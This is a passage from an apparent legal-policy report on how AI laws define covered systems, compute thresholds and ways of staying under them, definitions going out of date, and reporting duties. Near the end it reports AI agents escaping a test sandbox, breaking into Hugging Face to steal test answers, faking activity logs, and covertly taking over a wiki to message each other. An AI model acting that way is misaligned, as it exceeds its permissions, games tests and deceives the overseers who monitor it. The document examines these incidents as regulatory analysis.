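Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, from a law firm that represents employers, advises that companies whose managers play the predominant role "can properly note that they are not covered". This is correct if the managers really do play that role, because the city chose to regulate only tools that dominate the decision, and the rules allow an employer to hand the decision back to people. But if managers approve the software's top ten names just as they did before, the employer has changed only its paperwork. An investigator could settle the matter by checking the software's logs for how often managers departed from the ranking before and after the new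 policy. State bills that Fisher Phillips describes would extend coverage to these employers and let applicants sue the tools' developers as well.

### Avoiding a compute threshold

A developer can change the number of operations used to train a model by changing how it trains the model, but not by rewriting a policy document.

The simplest method is to train a model with slightly less computation than the threshold. A developer that had planned to use 1.05 × 10^25 operations could train on 10 per cent less data and finish at about 9.5 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the model would be nearly as capable. The European Commission could still designate that model as posing systemic risk, whereas the American frontier laws depend on a fixed figure. It is hard to call this method evasion, since legislators who choose a number accept that models just below it will not be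 covered.

A company gains little by splitting its training into several runs, because the EU, the FRONTIER Act and California's SB 53 all count later fine-tuning together with the original run. Hiring a contractor doesn't help in the EU either, because a company that has someone else develop a model and sells it under its own name is still the provider under the AI Act. California also counts a developer's revenue together with its affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its training to a subsidiary with no revenue.

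Dividing the work between independent companies is more promising. Suppose one firm trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and a second firm trains it further with 2.4 × 10^24. The total, 1.04 × 10^25, is over the EU threshold. But the first firm's model is below the threshold, and the second firm stays within the one-third rule, so it does not become the provider of a new model. Unless the Commission intervened, neither firm would have systemic-risk duties for the finished model.

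A single company could also train ten specialised models from scratch with 9 × 10^24 operations each and put them behind one interface that passes each question to the most suitable model. The models share no weights, so none crosses the threshold, although the product as a whole took 9 × 10^25 operations to train.

Distillation is another route. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculations could write one trillion of the 70-billion-parameter model's 15 trillion training tokens, which would take about 8 × 10^23 operations, at two per parameter for each token. If that text is private, the EU rules count those operations toward the smaller model, bringing its total to about 7.1 × 10^24. If the Commission also counted the compute used to train the larger model, the total would be about 4.3 × 10^25, well over the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's counting rule doesn't mention distillation.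 A company that distils its own frontier model remains a frontier developer because it trained the original, but a competitor that trains a model on the same outputs may have no duties.

No public evidence shows that any developer has used these methods for legal reasons. Companies distil models mainly because small ones are cheaper to run, and they train in stages because that is the usual way to build models. A cluster of models trained with just under 10^25 or 10^26 operations would suggest a legal motive, as would a plan for a larger run that a company cut short on its lawyers' advice. Outsiders can't look for a cluster while so many developers keep their compute figures secret. Companies slightly behind the leaders are probably the most tempted, since the leaders need far more compute than the thresholds allow to stay ahead.

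### Closing the gaps, and what it costs

Legislators can answer much of this with an anti-avoidance clause, under which officials disregard arrangements made to escape a law. The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, for example, forbids large online platform companies from splitting up their services to get under its size thresholds. A similar clause for AI could let a regulator add together training that two firms had divided to stay under a threshold. A power to designate individual models goes further because the regulator does not have to prove a motive.

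Neither tool extends a law beyond its subject. APHIS could regulate any engineered organism it had reason to believe was a plant pest, but that power did not cover the bluegrass, which was not a plant pest. The Commission's power likewise covers only general-purpose models.

Both tools also make it harder for a company to know its duties in advance. An anti-avoidance clause depends on purpose, but a developer that distils a model to save money may also be pleased to stay below a threshold, and would have to guess which motive a regulator would find more important. Under designation, a company that planned and paid for a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations might learn after the release that it must assess systemic risks. Such uncertainty does less harm if the regulator publishes its criteria and imposes only future duties, and much more if a company can be fined for having misjudged its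 position.

Advance rulings can restore some certainty. APHIS issues them through its "Am I Regulated?" process, and says its replies took 28 days on average in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with 190 days historically. The reliability of a reply depends on the developer's description, so APHIS told Yang to report anything that might affect its conclusion.

New York City could get a similar benefit more cheaply by requiring employers that use scoring software to state in writing why the law does not apply to them. Officials could then check that claim against the software's logs, and an employer that used such software and filed nothing would be in breach.

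## How do definitions go out of date, and can they be repaired?

A legal definition can stop working even if nobody tries to avoid it, because technology changes while the wording stays the same. The definition may become under-inclusive, meaning that it misses new technologies. Aspen Digital gives the example of early US telecommunications law, whose drafters had in mind telephone networks that hold a line open for each call. Networks that send data in separate packets, as the internet does, later proved hard to classify.

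A definition may also keep covering things that no longer matter, which makes it over-inclusive. This often happens when a definition uses fixed numbers. For example, a tax band that once applied only to the rich will cover ordinary workers after enough years of inflation.

Under-inclusion calls for a wider definition and over-inclusion for a narrower one, so repair is hardest when a definition has both problems at once.

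### How legislators rewrote the AI Act before it passed

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 defined an AI system as software that produced outputs for human-defined objectives and that developers had built with a technique listed in Annex I. The annex had three groups:

- machine learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems;
- "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

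The third group drew the most criticism. Glauner (2022) pointed out in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* that a program that computes a mean uses a statistical procedure, so the draft would have classified almost all software as AI. Glauner, who teaches AI in Germany, had given evidence on the draft to French and German parliamentary committees in May 2021.

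Glauner was right about the definition but overstated its consequences in claiming that it created unforeseeable risks for every company that used software. A program that averaged exam marks for a bar chart would have been AI under the draft, but its maker would have had no high-risk duties. Glauner also noticed that the definition was too narrow in one respect, because it covered only software and left out AI that engineers build directly into hardware.

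The Commission expected its list of techniques to go out of date, so the draft would have let it update Annex I without a new act of Parliament. Updating the list would not have solved a separate problem with the term "intended purpose", which the draft used to sort systems. A model that can write a poem, summarise a medical record and rank job applicants has no single purpose, and its developer could say that it intended none of the high-risk uses. The high-risk duties would then have fallen on whichever company built a recruitment tool on the model, and that company might have had no access to the training data and no way to change the weights.

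National governments were already discussing this problem in 2021, but it became urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

| Date | Text | Definition of AI | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's draft | Software built with listed techniques, including statistics | No specific rules |
| December 2022 | Position of the Council, which represents national governments | Machine learning and logic- or knowledge-based approaches, with no annex of techniques | Some high-risk duties, with the details left to the Commission |
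| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Close to the OECD's, with no techniques named | Duties for developers of "foundation models" |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Based on the OECD's revised wording | Separate duties for general-purpose models, and more above 10^25 FLOP |

The Council adopted its position six days after ChatGPT's release, so its text reflects the earlier debate. Parliament had another six months and went much further. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The compromise reached a few weeks later set light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for those above the compute threshold.

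Legislators could make these changes easily because the Act had not yet passed. If they had adopted the 2021 draft quickly, they would have had to amend a law that companies were already preparing to follow.

Deleting the annex did not settle which techniques count as AI. The Commission's 2025 guidelines reused the phrase "search and optimisation methods" as an example of logic-based AI. The argument over statistical methods also continued, now over whether logistic regression is covered. Legislators had removed a binding list that they could debate, and the Commission later replaced part of it with guidance that is not binding and not open to legislative debate.

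### Why a compute threshold ages

A compute threshold can become over-inclusive because developers keep using more computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. If growth continues at that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest training run will be a tenth of the size of the largest run in about a year and a half, and a hundredth in about three years.

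*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two were above 10^26. The count of 12 that circulated a year later therefore seems to use a narrower criterion. No newer count on the same basis has been found.

Forecasts from 2025 mainly show how hard it is to set a compute threshold in advance. Erben and colleagues projected between 25 and 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP across three dates up to August 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* extrapolated to a median of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

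Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is an example of over-inclusion. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly four times the EU threshold. Newer models are far more capable, but the compute used to train a model never falls, so the law still presumes that this one poses systemic risk unless Meta persuades the Commission otherwise.

More efficient training makes the same threshold under-inclusive. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model called V3 in December 2024. It uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula from the earlier calculations gives:

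6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek then trained V3 further to produce R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. Erben and colleagues estimate that this further training took about a fifth of R1's compute budget, which implies a total of roughly 4 × 10^24. R1 scored well above Llama 3.1 on difficult mathematics and science tests, with about a ninth of the compute. The EU's presumption therefore covers Llama 3.1 but not the stronger R1, unless the Commission designates R1 individually.

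Developers can also improve a model's answers by having it do more computation when someone uses it. A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1, from 2024, writes out lengthy reasoning before it answers. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 70-billion-parameter model uses 7 × 10^13 operations to write 500 tokens and 7 × 10^15 to write 50,000. The computation used to train a model to reason counts towards the threshold, but the computation it uses to answer does not, because a recital in the AI Act includes only activities that enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment".

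Erben and colleagues conclude that the link between compute and capability has weakened, but still consider compute the best measure available before a model's release. They say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

In 2025 they advised raising the EU threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that it covered only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argued that a regulator has limited staff, and that society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous. For example, software companies may use AI to fix the flaws that an older model could exploit.

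Raising the compute threshold fits the AI Act's wording, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, Llama 3.1 should stop meeting that definition. But a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better one. Developers will also need less compute each year to produce another model with the same ability. A regulator concerned with that ability would have to lower the threshold, and would then cover many harmless older models too.

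Erben and colleagues say that regulators need to choose between getting early warning from the leading models and covering every model at a given level of capability, because no single numerical threshold can do both for long.

A threshold could also move automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would account for growth in compute but not for gains in efficiency. It would also leave smaller developers unsure of their duties, since a competitor's next training run could change them. A leading company could influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose its largest run.

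### The American plant rule and its failed replacement

The US Department of Agriculture has already tried to repair an ageing technical definition in Part 340, its 1987 rule for engineered plants. The rule covered crops that contained harmless fragments of plant-pest DNA, but it missed plants such as the Scotts bluegrass, whose developers used no plant-pest DNA.

The department's plant health agency, APHIS, proposed replacements in 2008 and 2017 but withdrew both. Its third attempt, known as the SECURE rule, became final in 2020. The new rule no longer depended on plant-pest DNA and covered genetically engineered plants in general. It exempted plants with a single change of a kind that breeders could also achieve:

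- a deletion of any length;
- the replacement of one DNA letter by another;
- the insertion of a gene from the plant's own gene pool.

The CRISPR barley with one missing letter would have been exempt, even if its developer had used some plant-pest DNA to make it. Unless APHIS had already cleared the same combination of plant, trait and mechanism, a new grass with a weedkiller-tolerance gene from another species would have needed a review, even if its developer had used a gene gun. The rule dealt with the worst of both problems, but it still depended partly on how a plant was made.

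A coalition of environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a federal district court in California vacated the rule, cancelling its legal effect. The judge held that APHIS had acted arbitrarily because it had not adequately justified its exemptions or its departure from its earlier views. For example, both withdrawn proposals would have used the agency's powers over harmful weeds, but the final rule did not. The court was judging the agency's reasoning, so APHIS could adopt similar exemptions again if it explained them better.

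The original Part 340 came back into force, with its old faults, 16 years after APHIS first proposed replacing it. The gene-gun route also reopened.

In 2026 the department is considering what the Breakthrough Institute's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026) calls a "clean break" from Part 340, though no proposed text has been found. The institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation of biotechnology, wants a published list of warning signs that would trigger a review regardless of the breeder's technique. It cautions the department against replacing one process-based trigger with another.

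The institute also points out that a simpler rule can cost more to run at first. The department had sought an extra $9 million to implement the SECURE rule, partly for a website and for staff to keep up with new techniques. If experienced officials leave during the overhaul, the department may find it harder to judge plants by their risks, which takes more expertise than checking for pest DNA.

### What Loper Bright changed

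APHIS lost because of a long-standing requirement that agencies explain their decisions. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of June 2024 created a different obstacle for agencies that try to update a definition by reinterpreting it.

Under the *Chevron* decision of 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright* arose after federal officials required some herring boats to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, although the statute didn't clearly authorize this. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must work out the best reading of a statute for themselves. They may find an agency's expertise persuasive, but they don't have to defer to it.

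Under *Chevron*, if a word in a statutory definition had two reasonable meanings, an agency could use one for ten years and switch to the other when technology changed. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute has one best meaning, which does not change when a new kind of product appears.

Suppose a federal law covers models "designed for generality of output", and an agency decides that this includes a small protein-design model because the model can design many kinds of protein. Under *Chevron*, the agency would have needed to show only that the phrase was unclear and that its reading was reasonable. Now it would have to convince a judge that its reading is the best one, and it seems unlikely to succeed.

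The Supreme Court said that where Congress has expressly given an agency the power to change a definition, judges should check only whether the agency stayed within the limits of that power and gave good reasons. So when Congress writes a law, it has to anticipate which parts will need updating. The decision doesn't bind the EU, and state courts can follow their own rules when they interpret state law.

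### Comparing the repair tools

AI laws and bills contain several tools for updating a definition, which differ mainly in who has to act.

| Tool | Who decides | What can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The 10^25 threshold, up or down | The Commission largely controls the timing |
| EU guidelines | Commission | Its interpretation, including the 10^23 figure | Courts may disagree |
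| California's annual review | A state department recommends and the legislature decides | Definitions of frontier models and developers | Nothing changes unless the legislature acts |
| FRONTIER Act rulemaking | A Commerce Department official | Compute, revenue and spending thresholds, upwards only | Cannot bring in more efficient models |
| Sunset clause | Nobody has to act | The whole provision lapses | Useful parts lapse too |

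The EU's delegated act, which lets the Commission amend technical parts of a law, is the strongest of these on paper. Pinsent Masons says the Commission has a statutory duty to update the systemic-risk thresholds when necessary. But the Commission has considerable freedom to judge when that is. It planned to brief national governments on an update in September 2025, according to Bertuzzi, but there is no known amendment.

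When the Commission set its priorities for 2026, it moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the agenda, LexisNexis reported. This is unfortunate because better criteria would help the Commission designate efficient models that the ageing threshold misses.

Guidelines are quicker to change, and the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models include a section on their own review. Guidelines can change how the Commission interprets a term but not the term itself.

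California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether the legislature should update the law's main definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June 2026 federal draft had a similar system of annual recommendations, beginning in 2028. Such reviews create a public record of how a definition is going out of date, but they leave the decision to update it with elected legislators, who may be slow to act.

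The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the US House of Representatives, would let an official raise its thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them alone. The bill tells the official to choose the levels that best separate developers who present catastrophic risk from those who do not, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But greater efficiency is the main reason to lower a compute threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, only Congress could bring others like it under the Act.

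Under a separate bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but the change would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Congress's recent record suggests that this would rarely happen. Committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

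A sunset clause gives a slow legislature a deadline, because the law expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. The effect of doing nothing depends on what the clause ends. The three-year limit in the June draft applied to preemption, so if Congress had done nothing, states would have regained their power to regulate model development. A three-year limit on safety duties would instead end those duties if Congress deadlocked, even if the dangers had grown.

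### How much warning companies need

A definition that regulators can change quickly will stay closer to the technology, but it will make planning harder for companies. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers plan their computing infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training starts, and that a large run takes 2 to 6 months. The FRONTIER Act would delay any new threshold for at least 180 days after publication. That is long enough to finish most training runs under way, but it would give less protection to a company that had ordered its chips a year earlier.

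Advance notice matters much more when a threshold falls than when it rises. A company newly covered by a lower threshold may need to hire staff, test its model and improve its security, whereas a company that had prepared for safety duties loses little if a higher threshold removes them. This is a reason to give longer notice before lowering a threshold, but it doesn't justify forbidding reductions, as the FRONTIER Act would.

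Regulators can also reduce the uncertainty by publishing forecasts of their decisions. Erben and colleagues suggest non-binding ranges for future thresholds, so that a developer can estimate roughly where the threshold will be when its next model is ready. They would reserve sudden changes for extraordinary circumstances. The EU needs sudden changes less than the US would under the FRONTIER Act, because the Commission can designate one dangerous general-purpose model without changing the threshold for everyone else.

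## Which dangerous systems fall outside the definitions?

Even an up-to-date definition can miss systems that do serious harm. A law's safety coverage is the share of serious risks that someone has a legal duty to address. Nobody can calculate that share exactly, because there is no agreed list of them, but the idea is useful for comparing laws.

A system that falls outside an AI law may still be covered by other laws. The EU's AI Act does not cover a benefits calculator that runs on hand-written rules, but a welfare office that underpays people by relying on one still breaks social security law. However, other laws may not impose the same duties. A general law against causing harm, for example, may let victims sue afterwards without requiring anyone to test the system first or report a near miss.

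### Two public-benefit scandals

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme called Robodebt to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. A program compared the income people reported with tax office data. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures were annual, so the program spread them evenly over the year. An expert who reported to the public inquiry explained in The Conversation that this assumed stable earnings, which many students and people without standard hours don't have.

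Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work, then studied for 13 fortnights on benefits and truthfully reported no income. The average over the year is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, and that a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims followed in 2020. The royal commission found the scheme "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

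The Dutch tax authorities used a more advanced program to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The model was self-learning, meaning it could change how it worked without a programmer writing each change. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, mostly from low-income families and disproportionately from ethnic minorities. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

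The table shows how the two programs would fare under European and American definitions, if those had applied.

| Definition | Robodebt | Dutch risk model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Outside, because people wrote the rule | AI system, and probably high-risk |
| US federal definition of 2020 | Unclear | Covered |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Fits the definition, but a public office may have no duties | Same |
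| Training-compute thresholds | Outside | Outside |

A definition that depends on learning from data would have covered the Dutch model but not Robodebt, which harmed many more people.

An AI law might not have stopped Robodebt, because the scheme was already unlawful. A tribunal rejected income averaging in many decisions while the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The royal commission also heard that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality. They might have ignored an AI law too. A duty to notify people, like Colorado's, would have added little because the victims already received letters. A duty to test the method before launch would have had a better chance of stopping the scheme, if an outside body could have blocked it. Comparing the averages with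 a few hundred people's payslips would have exposed the error.

In the Dutch case, the AI Act's high-risk duties would have required human oversight and checks for bias, which might have revealed the discrimination earlier. They would not have changed the harsh benefit rules, under which parents who made small mistakes could have to repay their whole allowance. Data-protection law already applied, and the Dutch regulator later fined the tax authorities for how they used applicants' nationality. But the regulator wrote in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

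### Small biological models

The small biological model among the five test systems is outside every compute threshold now in force, but the United States briefly had a lower threshold for models of this kind. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about their cybersecurity, their tests for dangerous abilities and their other safety measures. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained on "primarily biological sequence data".

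Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined nearly a hundred biological models soon after the order. One of them, a Chinese protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. The formula used earlier puts its training at 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

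The word "primarily" excluded some models trained on extensive biological data. A general model that uses 10^25 operations is typically trained on about ten trillion tokens. Its developer could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences, and they would still be a minority of the data. The model would have been below the general threshold and exempt from the biological one.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no federal reporting duty for biological models is known to have replaced it. Later federal policy focuses on the companies that manufacture DNA. Under the government's AI Action Plan, institutions that receive federal research funding must use suppliers that screen DNA orders and verify customers, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Screening can stop a dangerous order regardless of how the customer designed the sequence. But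 the requirement doesn't apply to institutions without that funding, and screening may miss a sequence that resembles no known threat.

A later database from Epoch AI lists 1,196 AI models in biology released since September 2024. Where estimates exist, training took between 10^17 and 10^24 operations. Epoch AI thinks that the availability and quality of data limit these models more than computation does, so lowering a compute threshold would not reliably find the dangerous ones. Of the frontier language models in the database, 95 per cent have documented safeguards, compared with only 1.4 per cent of the other models.

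ESM3, a family of protein-design models, shows how a compute threshold can cover the wrong version of a model. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The largest has 98 billion and is available only through the developer's online service, which filters for safety. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) attributes 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest version, but *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) gives about the same figure for the largest.

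The formula supports Hopkins. A model with 1.4 billion parameters needs about 6.5 × 10^21 operations to read 771 billion tokens once, and it would have to read them about 165 times to reach the higher figure. The 2023 threshold would therefore have covered the version behind a safety filter but probably missed the one anyone can download.

The largest ESM3 model, which generates proteins, exceeds the EU guidelines' threshold of 10^23 training operations for general-purpose AI, but it does not produce text, speech, images or video. Hopkins argues that protein sequences could count as a language, because the Commission's guidelines don't specify human language. Qureshi and colleagues argue more convincingly that the Commission probably meant human language, which would exclude ESM3. The Commission gives speech as an example, and it chose language because models can use it to communicate, store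 knowledge and reason.

Hopkins also proposes that the Commission explain when a biological model is general enough to qualify. This proposal is more promising, because even the smallest ESM3 model has more than the billion parameters mentioned in the AI Act's recital on generality. The Act's criteria for systemic risk also mention biological sequences, so legislators evidently considered such data, though a chatbot that reads DNA could meet that criterion too.

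Researchers disagree about how dangerous these models are. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they call the judgment subjective. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of very large models to adopt safety protocols, build in a way to shut the models down and undergo outside audits. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, and wrote that a law on only the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security" (quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

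This is a good reason to add small biological models to such a bill, but it doesn't justify leaving large models unregulated. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it also leaves out small biological models.

### Models used only inside a company

AI companies often use a model themselves before they release it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Before release, a company may use the model to write code or help build its successor, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version will have.

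It is unclear whether the AI Act covers a company's internal use of AI. The Act applies to providers that place an AI system on the EU market or put it into service there. Putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so the Act arguably covers a company that gives its European staff an internal coding assistant. But the systemic-risk duties apply to general-purpose models, and for those the Act mentions only placing on the market.

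Pistillo's main answer relies on recital 97, which treats a model as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. The recital makes an exception for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also exempts systems and models made and used solely for scientific research, as well as testing before a product reaches the market or enters service.

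Pistillo's argument works well for a model that writes the code for a company's commercial products, because that code is plausibly essential to the products. It is weaker for a model that only helps researchers run experiments. If a company develops and uses a model entirely outside the EU, the Act could apply only if someone in the EU used the model's output.

SB 53 avoids most of these difficulties because its duties do not depend on a model's release. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must also send the state a summary of any assessments of that risk, normally every three months, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency services office.

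### Were OpenAI's agent incidents reportable?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with their usual safety filters switched off. Agents built on the models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

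SB 53 applies to unreleased models, yet a state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That threshold depends on a separate term, "critical safety incident", which the New York and Illinois laws define in the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the term's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires an incident to meet all three of its conditions.

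| Condition | Does the Hugging Face breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round controls or monitoring | Probably, because agents faked parts of their activity logs |
| This happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" | Probably, because the test measured hacking and not deception |
| The incident shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

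KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the second condition makes the exclusion narrower than that. Arnold and Llerena also doubted that the agents had been deceptive, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published the report describing the faked logs in late August, after the state official had testified, so the case for deception is now stronger than it was at the hearing.

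Arnold and Llerena think the third condition is the hardest to meet, since the breach injured nobody and did little damage compared with the catastrophes the law describes. But the condition requires evidence of greater risk, and hundreds of agents joining a cyberattack nobody had requested is some evidence of that, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

Their broader criticism is persuasive because a developer may not know whether its model was deceptive, or what the incident implies about future risk, until someone has investigated, and a report is meant to start that investigation. The June 2026 federal draft would not have made reporting depend on actual harm, but it also omitted deception as a reason to report, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

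In the EU, the duty to report serious incidents involving systemic-risk models applies only once a model is on the market. OpenAI said it never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But GPT-5.6 Sol's role in the breach might have been enough to require a report if that model was already on the EU market.

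OpenAI sent the Commission a report on a separate incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to each other. The law may not have required this report. Nobody has demonstrated measurable harm from the incident, and the EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines for cybersecurity breaches and serious harm but has no obvious deadline for harmless misbehaviour. Mission Local says that SB 53 did not cover the incident.

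California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which apply to businesses of every kind. Other laws may therefore cover conduct that SB 53 does not, though no court has yet ruled on the claims.

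The suit also shows that, without a clear reporting duty, the state missed prompt reports that could have alerted it before it had to investigate. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered subpoenas with little beyond what was already public. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself has asked California to strengthen SB 53.

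### The hornless cattle

Regulators may also miss a danger because the developer has not noticed it. The American company Recombinetics edited the DNA of dairy cattle to prevent them from growing horns. It copied a variant that some other cattle have naturally, and its researchers reported no unintended changes. On that evidence, the animals seemed equivalent to ones that breeders could have produced by crossing cattle.

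In 2019, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration re-examined the edited cattle's DNA data and found bacterial DNA that the company had not looked for. It came from a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that the researchers had used to deliver the hornless variant, and it included genes for antibiotic resistance.

Supporters of process-based regulation cite the case because a regulator who sees only a healthy hornless cow has no reason to look for plasmid fragments. They add that if the law had exempted the animals as equivalent to conventional ones, perhaps nobody would have checked.

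Supporters of product-based regulation reply that the fault was in the animals' DNA, and that scientists found it by examining the DNA. A rule against leftover foreign DNA would have covered these cattle without treating every edited animal as suspect. Supporters can also point out that nobody showed the bacterial DNA had harmed the cattle or would harm people who ate them.

Both sides are partly right, because scientists could tell from the process which fault was likely but had to test the product to find out whether it was there. An exemption or a lighter set of duties, such as the EU's category 1 for edited plants, is unsafe if it relies on a developer's untested claim that nothing else changed. AI laws that depend on companies' own reports have the same weakness. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face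 told it about the attack.

### What over-inclusion costs

Legislators could close many of these gaps with broader definitions, but those would also cover harmless systems. The cost of covering them depends mainly on the duties the law imposes. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the provider of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, in total about 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The estimate is rough, since it predates the final text and came from the institution proposing the law.

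If a statute wrongly counts a spreadsheet as high-risk, its maker may have to pay for documentation and checks that protect nobody. These costs apply only to high-risk systems.

The burden of regulating biological models would fall mostly on universities, which build most of the models in Epoch AI's newer database. Pathogen prediction is one of the database's smaller categories, while protein engineering and the design of small molecules, such as drugs, make up nearly half. If a law required risk assessments for all 1,196 models, officials would have to read many reports about ordinary drug research to find the few that mattered. Hopkins proposes reserving the strictest duties for the most powerful models and keeping an exemption for research. That would reduce the burden, but the exemption could also leave out a dangerous model that a university puts online.

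Incident reporting involves a similar trade-off. California's emergency services office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. This limit is sensible because too many trivial reports could hide the important ones. But current state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so Arnold and Llerena argue that the laws could cover many more incidents with little extra work, and require detailed reports only for the most serious.

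Older laws also reduce the need for broad definitions. EU data-protection law, for example, already applies to regression-based credit scores. When a system is already covered like this, a second set of duties may mostly add paperwork, unless it requires something the older law doesn't, such as testing before use.

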